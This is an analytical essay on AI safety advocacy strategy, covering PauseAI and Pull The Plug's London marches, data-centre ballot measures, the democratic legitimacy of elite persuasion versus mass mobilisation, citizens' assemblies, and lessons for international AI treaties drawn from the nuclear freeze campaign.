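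The people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence also rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are far too few to show that experts recognized flaws in the argument. But the pattern gives campaigners a reason to include the best objections from the start, because newcomers who have heard only one side may change their minds again when an industry lobbyist presents the other.

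## Would a mass movement for AI safety become a movement against AI in general?

A mass movement for AI safety would probably come to sound like a movement against AI in general, because most of the people it could recruit have other complaints, such as job losses, data centres, surveillance, the copying of artists' work, or chatbots that harm children. A movement that grows by allying with them has to take up some of their aims. It could keep working on catastrophic risk, but more of its members would rather work on something else.

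Suppose 1,000 people have joined a movement to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it merges with groups that have 4,000 members, one in ten of whom cares most about catastrophe. The merged movement has 1,400 members who put catastrophe first, 40 percent more than before, but they make up only 28 percent of the total. If the leaders keep campaigning for a pause in AI development and can bring all 5,000 people to a march, the merger helps their campaign. If the members vote on what to demand, they may choose a campaign about jobs instead.

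### How other causes could take over

Leicht calls such a takeover "capture", and he thinks it is likely because of how organisers have to recruit. Few people will join a movement because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will appeal to existing anger about jobs, the environment or inequality. Those causes have simpler demands and more visible results. When safety leaders struggle to say what the movement should ask for next, members will turn to a cause with a ready answer. Leicht also expects a fairly populist US election in 2028, which would give politicians a reason to encourage this shift.

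He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. The coalition could not easily have moved on to another issue, and the UK Independence Party did poorly after the referendum. But the Leave campaign won, which gives PauseAI some reason to hope that people who disagree about almost everything can win a single demand together. Supporters of a pause would have to defend it for years, however, whereas a referendum is over in a day.

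Leicht would prefer narrow groups, each representing people with one concern. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress with legislation against sexual images of children. Similar groups could represent workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. A single-issue group is harder to capture, and when it makes a mistake, the public is less likely to blame AI safety organisations. Safety advocates could still count on its support in particular legislative fights.

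The weakness of this plan is that catastrophic risk is nobody's main issue. If legislators offered strong child protection in exchange for weak audits, a children's group would have good reason to accept. Encode also sponsored both of Scott Wiener's California bills on catastrophic risk, SB 1047 and SB 53, but this makes it a broader organisation than the ones Leicht recommends.

### The case for a broad coalition

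Leicht fears that a movement with many causes would win laws that leave out extinction risk. Transformer answers that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so advocates may need a coalition to get it into law at all. Alex McCoy of Humans First expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

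McCoy describes jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as all "symptoms" of a few billionaire investors and executives holding enormous power without having to answer for it. On this view, someone who resents an AI company for replacing her is already close to worrying about superintelligence. John Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, likewise wants campaigners to take "side roads" through whatever people already care about.

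McCoy's diagnosis fits some policies well. Independent inspectors inside AI companies would limit executives' power and might also catch a dangerous model. But a company could pay artists fairly, protect its workers' jobs and obey every instruction from an elected government, and still build a system that nobody can control. Fixing the problem McCoy identifies would therefore leave part of the catastrophic risk.

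Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, told Transformer that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and future dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments partly support her, since headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Leicht has the opposite worry, that present harms could take up most of the limited number of speeches and demands a coalition can make.

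### What the London marchers wanted

PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together through London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI advertised the march as the first time groups with different concerns about AI had united. The official demand, according to PauseAI (2026), was that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

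The marchers had a much longer list of concerns. Transformer's reporter heard frequent complaints about data centres and their use of water. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that supported the march, was coordinating protests against data centres around Britain that weekend. A picture-book author had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted the government to license AI for legitimate uses only. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children. One guest speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

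PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and some marchers had come because of it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, cited Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK thought the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that the crowd shared a wish for a pause. But sayyesdono, a blogger who attended, wrote in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that he disliked the "doomer" speeches about AGI because he thought they added to the hype about the technology.

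*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march "a great success of coalition building" and says the two groups attended in equal numbers. The London marches that followed offer a test of whether the alliance changed either group's message.

| March | Organisers | Main demand | Concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | Company chiefs should back a pause | Environment, creative work, jobs, children, corporate power, extinction |
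| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | A pause in advanced AI development | Extinction and loss of control |
| 5 December 2026 (planned) | Pull The Plug | Regulation and democratic oversight of AI | Data centres, surveillance, misinformation, copyright, discrimination |

PauseAI had evidently not drifted by November. The marchers Yeni Şafak interviewed talked about human extinction, and one called cybersecurity important but separate from the risk that had brought him there. The newspaper interviewed only a few people, but their answers fit PauseAI's official demand better than most of what people told Transformer in February.

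Pull The Plug's invitation to its December march does not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause, although the group had co-organised a march for a pause nine months earlier. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* welcomes "any and all organisations" to the march. The February alliance therefore gave PauseAI a bigger crowd for a day but not a partner that campaigns for a pause.

People who fear catastrophe can also end up serving other causes. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that Emma, a bartender who filmed Pull The Plug's protest at an industry dinner, had joined out of alarm about catastrophic risk. But the activists in her video shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" and told the guests that nobody had consented to what they planned to build. A politician who saw the video would learn that people are angry with AI companies, but not that the woman filming wanted protection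 from superintelligence.

### The fight over data centres

Opponents of data centres have built a far larger movement than AI safety campaigners have. By the end of March 2026, 833 groups were active in 49 US states, more than twice as many as three months earlier, according to Data Center Watch (2026), a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs. In those three months, opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) adds that legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and that Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban.

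In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens had started more than half of the measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports an estimate from the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from one side of the dispute, but the results would be impressive even if the industry's spending advantage were much smaller.

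These voters had mostly organised around local problems. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, found that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI facility. Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to Fortune (2026), so many opponents must have reasons other than effects on their own neighbourhood. Those reasons could include higher electricity prices and dislike of AI, though few answers in the August survey of opponents expressed a broad distrust of AI.

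Campaigners who want to slow frontier AI might welcome the bans whatever the voters' reasons. A ban could slow development of the most capable models, move it elsewhere, or leave it unaffected.

Many of the measures against data centres will have little effect on AI development. Some apply only for a limited period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A developer might avoid the ban by installing a cooling system that needs less water, which would satisfy neighbours without addressing superintelligence.

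Other limits are harder to avoid, especially the common cap of 25 megawatts on a site's power demand. Applied Digital is building a campus more than eleven times that size in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. The industry's only win in November was in Harwood, where voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune, says the company chose the town for its cool climate, access to energy and "pro-business landscape". Construction began more than a year before the November votes, so the company did not choose Harwood because of the bans, but a company that loses a vote in Ohio can look for a similar town.

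Whether opposition slows AI overall depends on how much of the lost computing power companies cannot replace. The $130 billion of disrupted projects equals about 18 percent of the $725 billion that Fortune says the largest US technology companies set aside for capital spending in 2026. The figures are only loosely comparable, because a project's cost may be spread over several years and a delayed project may still open. As a rough upper guess, if opposition kept a company's computing power permanently 18 percent below its plans, and the planned amount doubled every year, the company would reach each level about three and a half months late. A one-year delay would require keeping its computing power at half the planned amount.

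A frontier developer could shorten that delay by giving its next model priority over customers or smaller experiments. Local bans have therefore probably done more to move construction and raise its cost than to slow frontier development. Bans in many states could slow it more. But the delay would make AI safer only if governments or researchers used the extra months well, and none of these ballot measures required them to.

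### Would a general anti-AI movement help?

A movement against AI in general would support some policies that reduce catastrophic risk, some that make little difference and some that increase it.

| Likely effect on catastrophic risk | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Blocking a federal ban on state AI laws | Laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force |
| Roughly neutral | Making companies pay artists for training data | Models cost more to build but are no easier to control |
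| Harms | Banning the release of new models while letting companies use them internally | Outsiders learn less about models that could still escape |

Such a movement is most useful when safety advocates want to stop something. Parents, artists and state officials did not need to agree about superintelligence to oppose the moratorium in 2025. The movement would be a less reliable ally when a policy requires governments to work closely with AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, depends on companies giving it early access to their models, and people who want nothing to do with those companies may see this arrangement as collusion.

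Safety campaigners can also cooperate with other groups on one bill without merging with them. PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition for an AI Liability Bill, which *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass soon. The law would make developers pay for harm that their systems cause, so it could appeal to people with very different grievances. It would do less to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. But each partner could support the bill for its own reasons and leave the coalition afterwards without having changed its aims.

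### PauseAI's safeguards

PauseAI tries to prevent drift mainly by controlling what its national groups may do in its name. Da Rui and Fournes explain that the groups can run their own campaigns, but must follow a charter and a code of conduct and cannot contradict the organisation's founding documents. The central organisation supplies approved training material and can withdraw a group's licence to use the PauseAI brand. A group that became a campaign against data centres could therefore continue, but might have to change its name.

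PauseAI's name guards against harmful drift, because politicians who meet the group know what it wants and members who would rather campaign for something else have an obvious reason to go elsewhere. But the name could also prevent a sensible change of policy. Da Rui and Fournes regard a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would switch to a better one if it appeared, which would be awkward for a group called PauseAI.

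These rules constrain chapters more than they constrain supporters. PauseAI UK treats job automation and autonomous weapons as "a good stepping stone" towards thinking about extinction, but some of the people it recruits that way may never go on to think about extinction. PauseAI could find out by checking whether volunteers who joined because of jobs later write to politicians about a pause. Some other members are already very committed to preventing extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold to try to prevent it.

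PauseAI is strictest about violence. It promises to cut ties publicly with anyone who advocates violence, and refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster it. da Rui and Fournes are wary of what they call the "occasionally violence-infused ethos" of the wider anti-AI scene, and think that association with violence could destroy the movement's legitimacy if PauseAI reacted too slowly. The attack on Sam Altman's home still linked PauseAI to violence, because the suspect had posted in its public chat. A rule about allies cannot stop a stranger from joining a chat server, so PauseAI also constantly argues for nonviolence to try to make it a norm among its supporters.

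Pull The Plug uses direct action but describes itself as nonviolent, so marching with it does not break PauseAI's nonviolence rule. The joint march is harder to reconcile with another PauseAI safeguard, avoiding association with general anti-AI sentiment. A passer-by in February would have seen complaints about water, copyright and Big Tech alongside the call for a pause, and could not have known which organisation supported each. PauseAI could ask future partners to include the call for a pause in their own publicity, which would show before the march whether they support it.

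## Which strategy has the better claim to democratic legitimacy?

Mass mobilization has the better claim to democratic legitimacy if legitimacy comes from letting people take part. Elite persuasion has a reasonable claim if it leads to policies that protect people and voters can see who advises their representatives. But nobody elected the advisers or the marchers, and wealthy donors pay for much of what both groups do.

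### Participation and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A decision gets the first from citizens' participation and the second from solving their problems. For example, voters don't set interest rates, but many accept a central bank's authority because it keeps prices fairly stable. Mass mobilization relies mostly on input legitimacy, and elite persuasion relies mostly on output legitimacy.

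People who work quietly to prevent an AI catastrophe have no measure of success comparable to a central bank's inflation rate. The public has to take their success largely on trust, so it matters more that outsiders can check how they work.

Another test of legitimacy is whether everyone affected by a decision has a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Such a broad vote is easier to justify for superintelligence, because a system that escaped human control could kill people even in countries with no AI industry. The principle counts heavily against leaving the decision to a few chief executives. It also gives little legitimacy to a few hundred marchers in London, or even to all Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

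### The fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the best-known complaint against elite persuasion. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit Open Philanthropy had helped create, ran the fellowship. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

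Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and fellows might help write the laws that would govern both companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared that the network's experts would push for licences that only the largest companies could get. Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND had written in an email that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND said the document was not final.

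Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that they need not hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that its grant to OpenAI had bought no shares and that rules on frontier models would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work.

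The article is good evidence that the network had unusual access, but much weaker evidence that the fellows changed any law. The senators' offices insisted that they made their own decisions. The best criticism came from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. That is a fair demand even if every fellow is honest, because voters can't allow for an influence they don't know about.

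The network's advantage did not last. The following year, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a rival campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. He introduced the AI Kill Switch Act only after the attack on Hugging Face. By 2025, according to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration tracked where safety money went and dismissed much of the advice they could trace to major donors. Relying on a few donors had therefore reduced the field's influence as well as its legitimacy.

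### Advice that voters can see

Legislatures rely on unelected advisers. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Until they do, a senator who turned away every donor-funded adviser would still hear from AI companies, which have far more money. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows, so Horizon's arrangement was not unusual.

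ControlAI's campaign in Westminster is easier to defend than a private email to staffers because its statement and the names of the politicians who signed it are public. A voter in Leeds who dislikes the superintelligence bill can see that Alex Sobel introduced it and vote against him.

Two events in late 2026 also differed in how openly powerful people took advice. When Andy Burnham warned MPs about AI on 30 November, he relied on unelected experts, but he asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter to him. He said in a statement from 10 Downing Street that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments". Four days later King Charles III gathered representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for the launch of ten principles for responsible AI. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* notes that the monarchy can still nudge policymakers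 and business leaders behind the scenes. Neither the king nor the companies were elected, which matters little while the principles are only guidelines but would matter a great deal if ministers treated them as a substitute for a law.

### Whom do the marchers speak for?

Most people don't join marches, even though anyone can. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and working parents. A Saturday march probably has a similar bias. Even if PauseAI UK recruited the 10,000 volunteers it wants, they would be about one in 7,000 people in Britain.

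Turnout at a march is useful information because it shows how strongly some people feel, which a vote does not. Polls suggest that many who stay at home also want stricter rules, but the marchers can't claim that the public has endorsed their particular demands. A petition to the UK Parliament for a citizens' assembly on AI, whose recommendations the government would have to enact, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Few people had probably heard of the petition, so the low count is evidence that campaigners had not yet built visible demand for the idea, not that the public opposes it.

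Some popular campaigns also begin in private. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, reportedly without knowing who else was coming. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* says that the Future of Life Institute's declaration on keeping humans in charge came out of this meeting. The institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Leaders of the unions that signed the declaration must answer to their members, so their support has more democratic weight than a celebrity's. Still, most of those members joined over pay and conditions, and may never have discussed superintelligence.

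Donors influence which campaigns the public hears from. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA* cites Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. If she is right, a few donors' preference for elite persuasion helped keep public campaigning small.

### When does organising become astroturfing?

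Leicht fears that paying to build a movement would discredit public support that already exists. Senators took opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws seriously because they thought it was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year building organisations on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have traced waves of calls to those groups. Senators might then have ignored every caller, including those who would have called anyway.

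Eastman (2026) made this kind of accusation in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published in September 2026 on the conservative website Legal Insurrection. Eastman put the word "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. That month, Vice President Vance raised a similar suspicion about AI companies that ask for regulation in his "Trojan horse" remark. Matching T-shirts are evidence that somebody organised a protest, but the people wearing them can still be sincere.

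Supporters of movement-building told Leicht that votes count no matter who encouraged people to cast them. Unions, churches and environmental groups all pay organisers, and the practice becomes astroturfing only when an organised interest hides its role. Campaign groups also prompted the emails in Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, and those emails still changed legislators' votes. Leicht's warning therefore seems too broad as an argument against all funded organising, but it is a good argument against secret funding.

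Pull The Plug is more open to the charge than most groups. It calls itself a grassroots movement of "ordinary people", but takes money from an anonymous donor who works in AI. Its members may be sincere, and the donor may fear retaliation at work. But outsiders can't check whether the donor's employer would gain from a protest against Nvidia or another company. The group could at least publish the size of the donation and the employer's name.

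### Could a lottery do better?

A citizens' assembly is meant to avoid relying on either self-selected activists or hidden advisers. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes one as a broadly representative group of about 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations.

A smaller assembly met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 (about 2.5 percent of those invited) were willing to attend. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the right. The organisers weighted the final draw of 40 members to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured,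 such as an unusual interest in technology.

Marcel Salathé, from the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. Members also questioned two national politicians and another outside expert. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and on average left with a more favourable view of AI. The lectures may simply have corrected misunderstandings, but people new to a subject can't easily tell whether an expert has left out an important argument.

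The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the proposals dealt specifically with that danger, though the assembly asked in its preamble for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. An English panel that met during the 2023 Bletchley summit went further on international governance, recommending a global body that would include citizens as well as experts and governments (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Neither result gives PauseAI much reason to assume that an informed public would choose a pause.

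The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society. Pull The Plug promised to set up an assembly itself if the British government refused to. It now says Britain has had its "first major Citizens' Assembly on AI", and invited people to discuss the resulting "democratic people's mandate" on 5 December 2026. The invitation omits who ran the assembly, how they chose its members and what it recommended, so readers cannot judge from it whether the mandate is democratic.

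When campaigners run an assembly, people will naturally suspect them of steering it. The campaign group Assemble held one in 2025 that backed a wealth tax and an arms embargo on Israel, according to Byline Times' *'House of the People' Citizens' Assembly Provides Alternative to UK's Far-Right Descent* (2025). Its members may have reached those conclusions freely, but a conservative would reasonably ask who invited the speakers and wrote the questions.

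Pull The Plug wants the decisions of citizens' assemblies to bind the government. Otherwise politicians can ignore them, as France's government did with many proposals from its 2019–20 climate convention, despite President Macron's promise to pass them on "without filter". But voters can't remove assembly members who make a bad decision. A small assembly can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 percent of the public favour a pause, there is nearly a one in three chance that a simple random draw of 40 people won't contain a majority in favour. With 100 people, the chance is still about 18 percent.

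Ireland gave a citizens' assembly influence in a better way, by having it help put a considered proposal to a public vote. The assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters repealed the ban by roughly two to one.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a more limited power for an American council of 100 randomly selected citizens. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies could decline to adopt any of the three, but would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required one. This would give the council leverage without letting it write criminal law. The contract requirement would not, however, address a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

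Enríquez and colleagues suggest using AI to include far more people, for example by summarising thousands of contributions, but acknowledge that such summaries often underrepresent minority views. In a debate about AI regulation, people would also rely on software from companies whose future they were deciding. The Swiss members were proud of having deliberated without AI.

### Can the danger justify overruling the public?

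Suppose most voters oppose a pause in AI development because it would delay new medicines, while officials think continuing carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The case for imposing a pause is that voters can lift it later but can't reverse extinction. Children and people abroad would also bear the risk without a vote. Democracies already prevent majorities from abolishing a minority's basic rights, and a right not to be killed by somebody else's experiment seems at least as important.

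One objection to letting officials overrule voters is that experts disagree widely about the officials' 10 percent estimate. A government that can overrule voters whenever it fears a catastrophe also has a strong incentive to claim that one is likely. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the official most willing to act alone may be the one who has most overestimated the danger. An executive could use the same reasoning to build superintelligence against the public's wishes, by claiming that each year of delay means millions of deaths that AI could have prevented. Sam Altman's 2015 email shows how readily someone who fears AI can decide privately that he should help build it.

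These objections are weaker against a short emergency halt that a legislature has authorised in advance. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would let officials act before the public had formed a view, but Congress would have granted the power and could withdraw it. A court could review each order, and an automatic expiry date would force officials to justify an extension.

Most voters in 2026 wanted more caution than their governments had required, so advocates of ordinary safety rules rarely had to choose between following public opinion and reducing risk. Advocates of a ban may have to, since few of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a ban to binding oversight. A member of Congress who thinks oversight would fail can still vote for Sanders and Casar's ban, since representatives may use their own judgement, but she would have to defend that vote to constituents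 at the next election.

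## What can public pressure do where the decision is international or a government is authoritarian?

An American or British movement can make it easier for its own leaders to sign an AI treaty, but it has no direct way to press the Chinese government. A pause would probably need both the United States and China, because if only one stopped, developers in the other could carry on. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore relies on a coalition led by the two. PauseAI can march through London or San Francisco, but a march in Beijing needs permission from the police, who would be very unlikely to give it to people demanding a halt to a technology that the government promotes.

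### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a "two-level game" in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and with the people at home whose consent they need. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that could win enough support at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Authoritarian governments have win-sets too. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, when the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's leader may likewise need cooperation from the army, the security services and ministries that want faster AI development, even though he has no Senate to persuade.

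A larger win-set, the range of agreements that would be approved at home, makes agreement more likely, but it weakens a negotiator's position because he can no longer claim that his legislature would refuse. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Suppose the United States and China negotiate caps on the computing power each may use to train its largest models, and disagree only about how much higher the American cap should be. If their win-sets overlap, they split the difference. The numbers below are invented.

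| What American campaigners achieve | Lowest US cap the Senate accepts | Highest US cap China accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 times China's | 3 times China's | No treaty |
| Voters fear having no treaty | 2 times | 3 times | Treaty at 2.5 times |
| Voters want a treaty on almost any terms | Equal caps | 3 times | Treaty at 2 times |
| The US pauses without a treaty | 2 times | Equal caps | No treaty |

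Public pressure makes the treaty possible when it lowers the Senate's minimum from four to two. Lowering it further only gets the United States worse terms, because a treaty was already possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe may not mind, since both treaties restrain both countries, but senators probably will. In the last row, China already has American restraint, so it sees less reason to make concessions for it.

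Whether a lone American pause would make China less willing to hold back depends on how Beijing sees the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the game that supporters of racing have in mind. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A Chinese government that believed this would race whatever America did. In Grace's game, by contrast, each player does best by copying the other, so a believable American pause would encourage a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing might make sense if a rival were certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and countries can influence what their rivals do. Campaigners don't have to settle this argument if they ask for a pause that binds both countries, as PauseAI does.

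Publicity can also shrink a country's win-set, the range of international agreements that could be ratified at home. Putnam notes that political attention often brings in people who don't mind if talks fail, as it seems to have done over the Panama Canal. On AI, these could be voters who fear China more than they fear the technology. Many Republican voters already want America to act alone on AI regulation, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A campaign that drew attention to an AI treaty but made it look like a Democratic cause might leave it with fewer votes.

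Foreign pressure works best when someone inside the other government already wants the same policy. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to stimulate the West German economy. He acted reluctant, but Putnam found that he privately favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed". An American movement might similarly help Chinese officials who want limits on AI by enabling the US government to make an offer that those officials could take to their colleagues.

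### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent is the American campaign in the early 1980s for a US-Soviet freeze on nuclear arsenals. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Voters in nine states approved freeze measures that year. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and the two countries never agreed to a freeze.

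Historians disagree about how much the movement changed President Reagan's policy. Lawrence Wittner credits it with pushing him towards arms control and away from loose talk of fighting a nuclear war. Jeffrey Knopf also argues that protest helped bring the administration into negotiations, and talks on long-range weapons began in the same month as the Central Park rally. Beth Fischer gives more weight to the autumn of 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders and Reagan learned how close the two sides might have come to war. A fourth account credits Reagan's military build-up with forcing the Soviet Union to give way. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, calls the importance given to Reagan's hard line "conservative mythology".

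The electoral evidence is unfavorable to the nuclear freeze movement. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. But by then Reagan had begun to speak more warmly of negotiation, so he may have won partly by giving worried voters some of what they wanted.

Reagan had also offered the public an alternative to a freeze. Nine months after the Central Park rally, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a space-based shield that he claimed would make Soviet missiles useless. The plan addressed the public's fear without limiting American weapons. A president under pressure over AI could similarly promise to build a safe superintelligence first.

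The nuclear freeze movement probably widened the range of agreements that American politicians could accept. But an agreement also required a willing Soviet leader, and the movement could not put one in power. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came only in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

### The physicist who advised Gorbachev

A small group of scientists influenced Soviet policy in a way the crowd in Central Park could not. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* found that foreign scientists, doctors and peace activists had an effect on the Soviet side. In a 1995 article, he described a paradox in their success: the Soviet system shut out nearly everyone, but an idea that reached the leader could become policy very quickly.

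Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had access to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he recalled lobbying Marshal Akhromeev, a senior commander, for a halt to tests of anti-satellite weapons. His lobbying succeeded, and Andropov declared a halt in August 1983. The Reagan administration did not match it, but Velikhov noted that Democrats in Congress cut off money for American tests.

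In December 1984 Velikhov went to Britain with Gorbachev, and he became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That August Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. Reagan declined to join him, partly because American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviets could hide explosions underground. Velikhov and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, then agreed to set up joint earthquake-monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan in July 1986.

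Von Hippel and colleagues think this openness had a dramatic effect on the House, which voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate lacked the votes for another six years. President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium in October 1992, ten years after the Central Park rally.

The three physicists took part in these events, so they have reason to remember their work as important. There is little independent evidence. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* records that Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to end the arms race and might have stopped testing without Velikhov. But the monitoring stations removed a practical objection to a test ban, and scientists from one country could not have built them alone.

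In Kurokawa and von Hippel's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), von Hippel says the Americans hoped that their Soviet partners were influential, "but we didn't know". A donor judging the meetings in 1984 would have seen little return. Scientific contacts with China could look equally useless for years, and most of them may be.

### How Chinese opinion reaches the government

Chinese people appear much more hopeful about AI than Americans. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology the government favours. These answers are weak evidence of whether Chinese people would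 support a pause, because someone can enjoy AI products and still want limits on the most dangerous systems.

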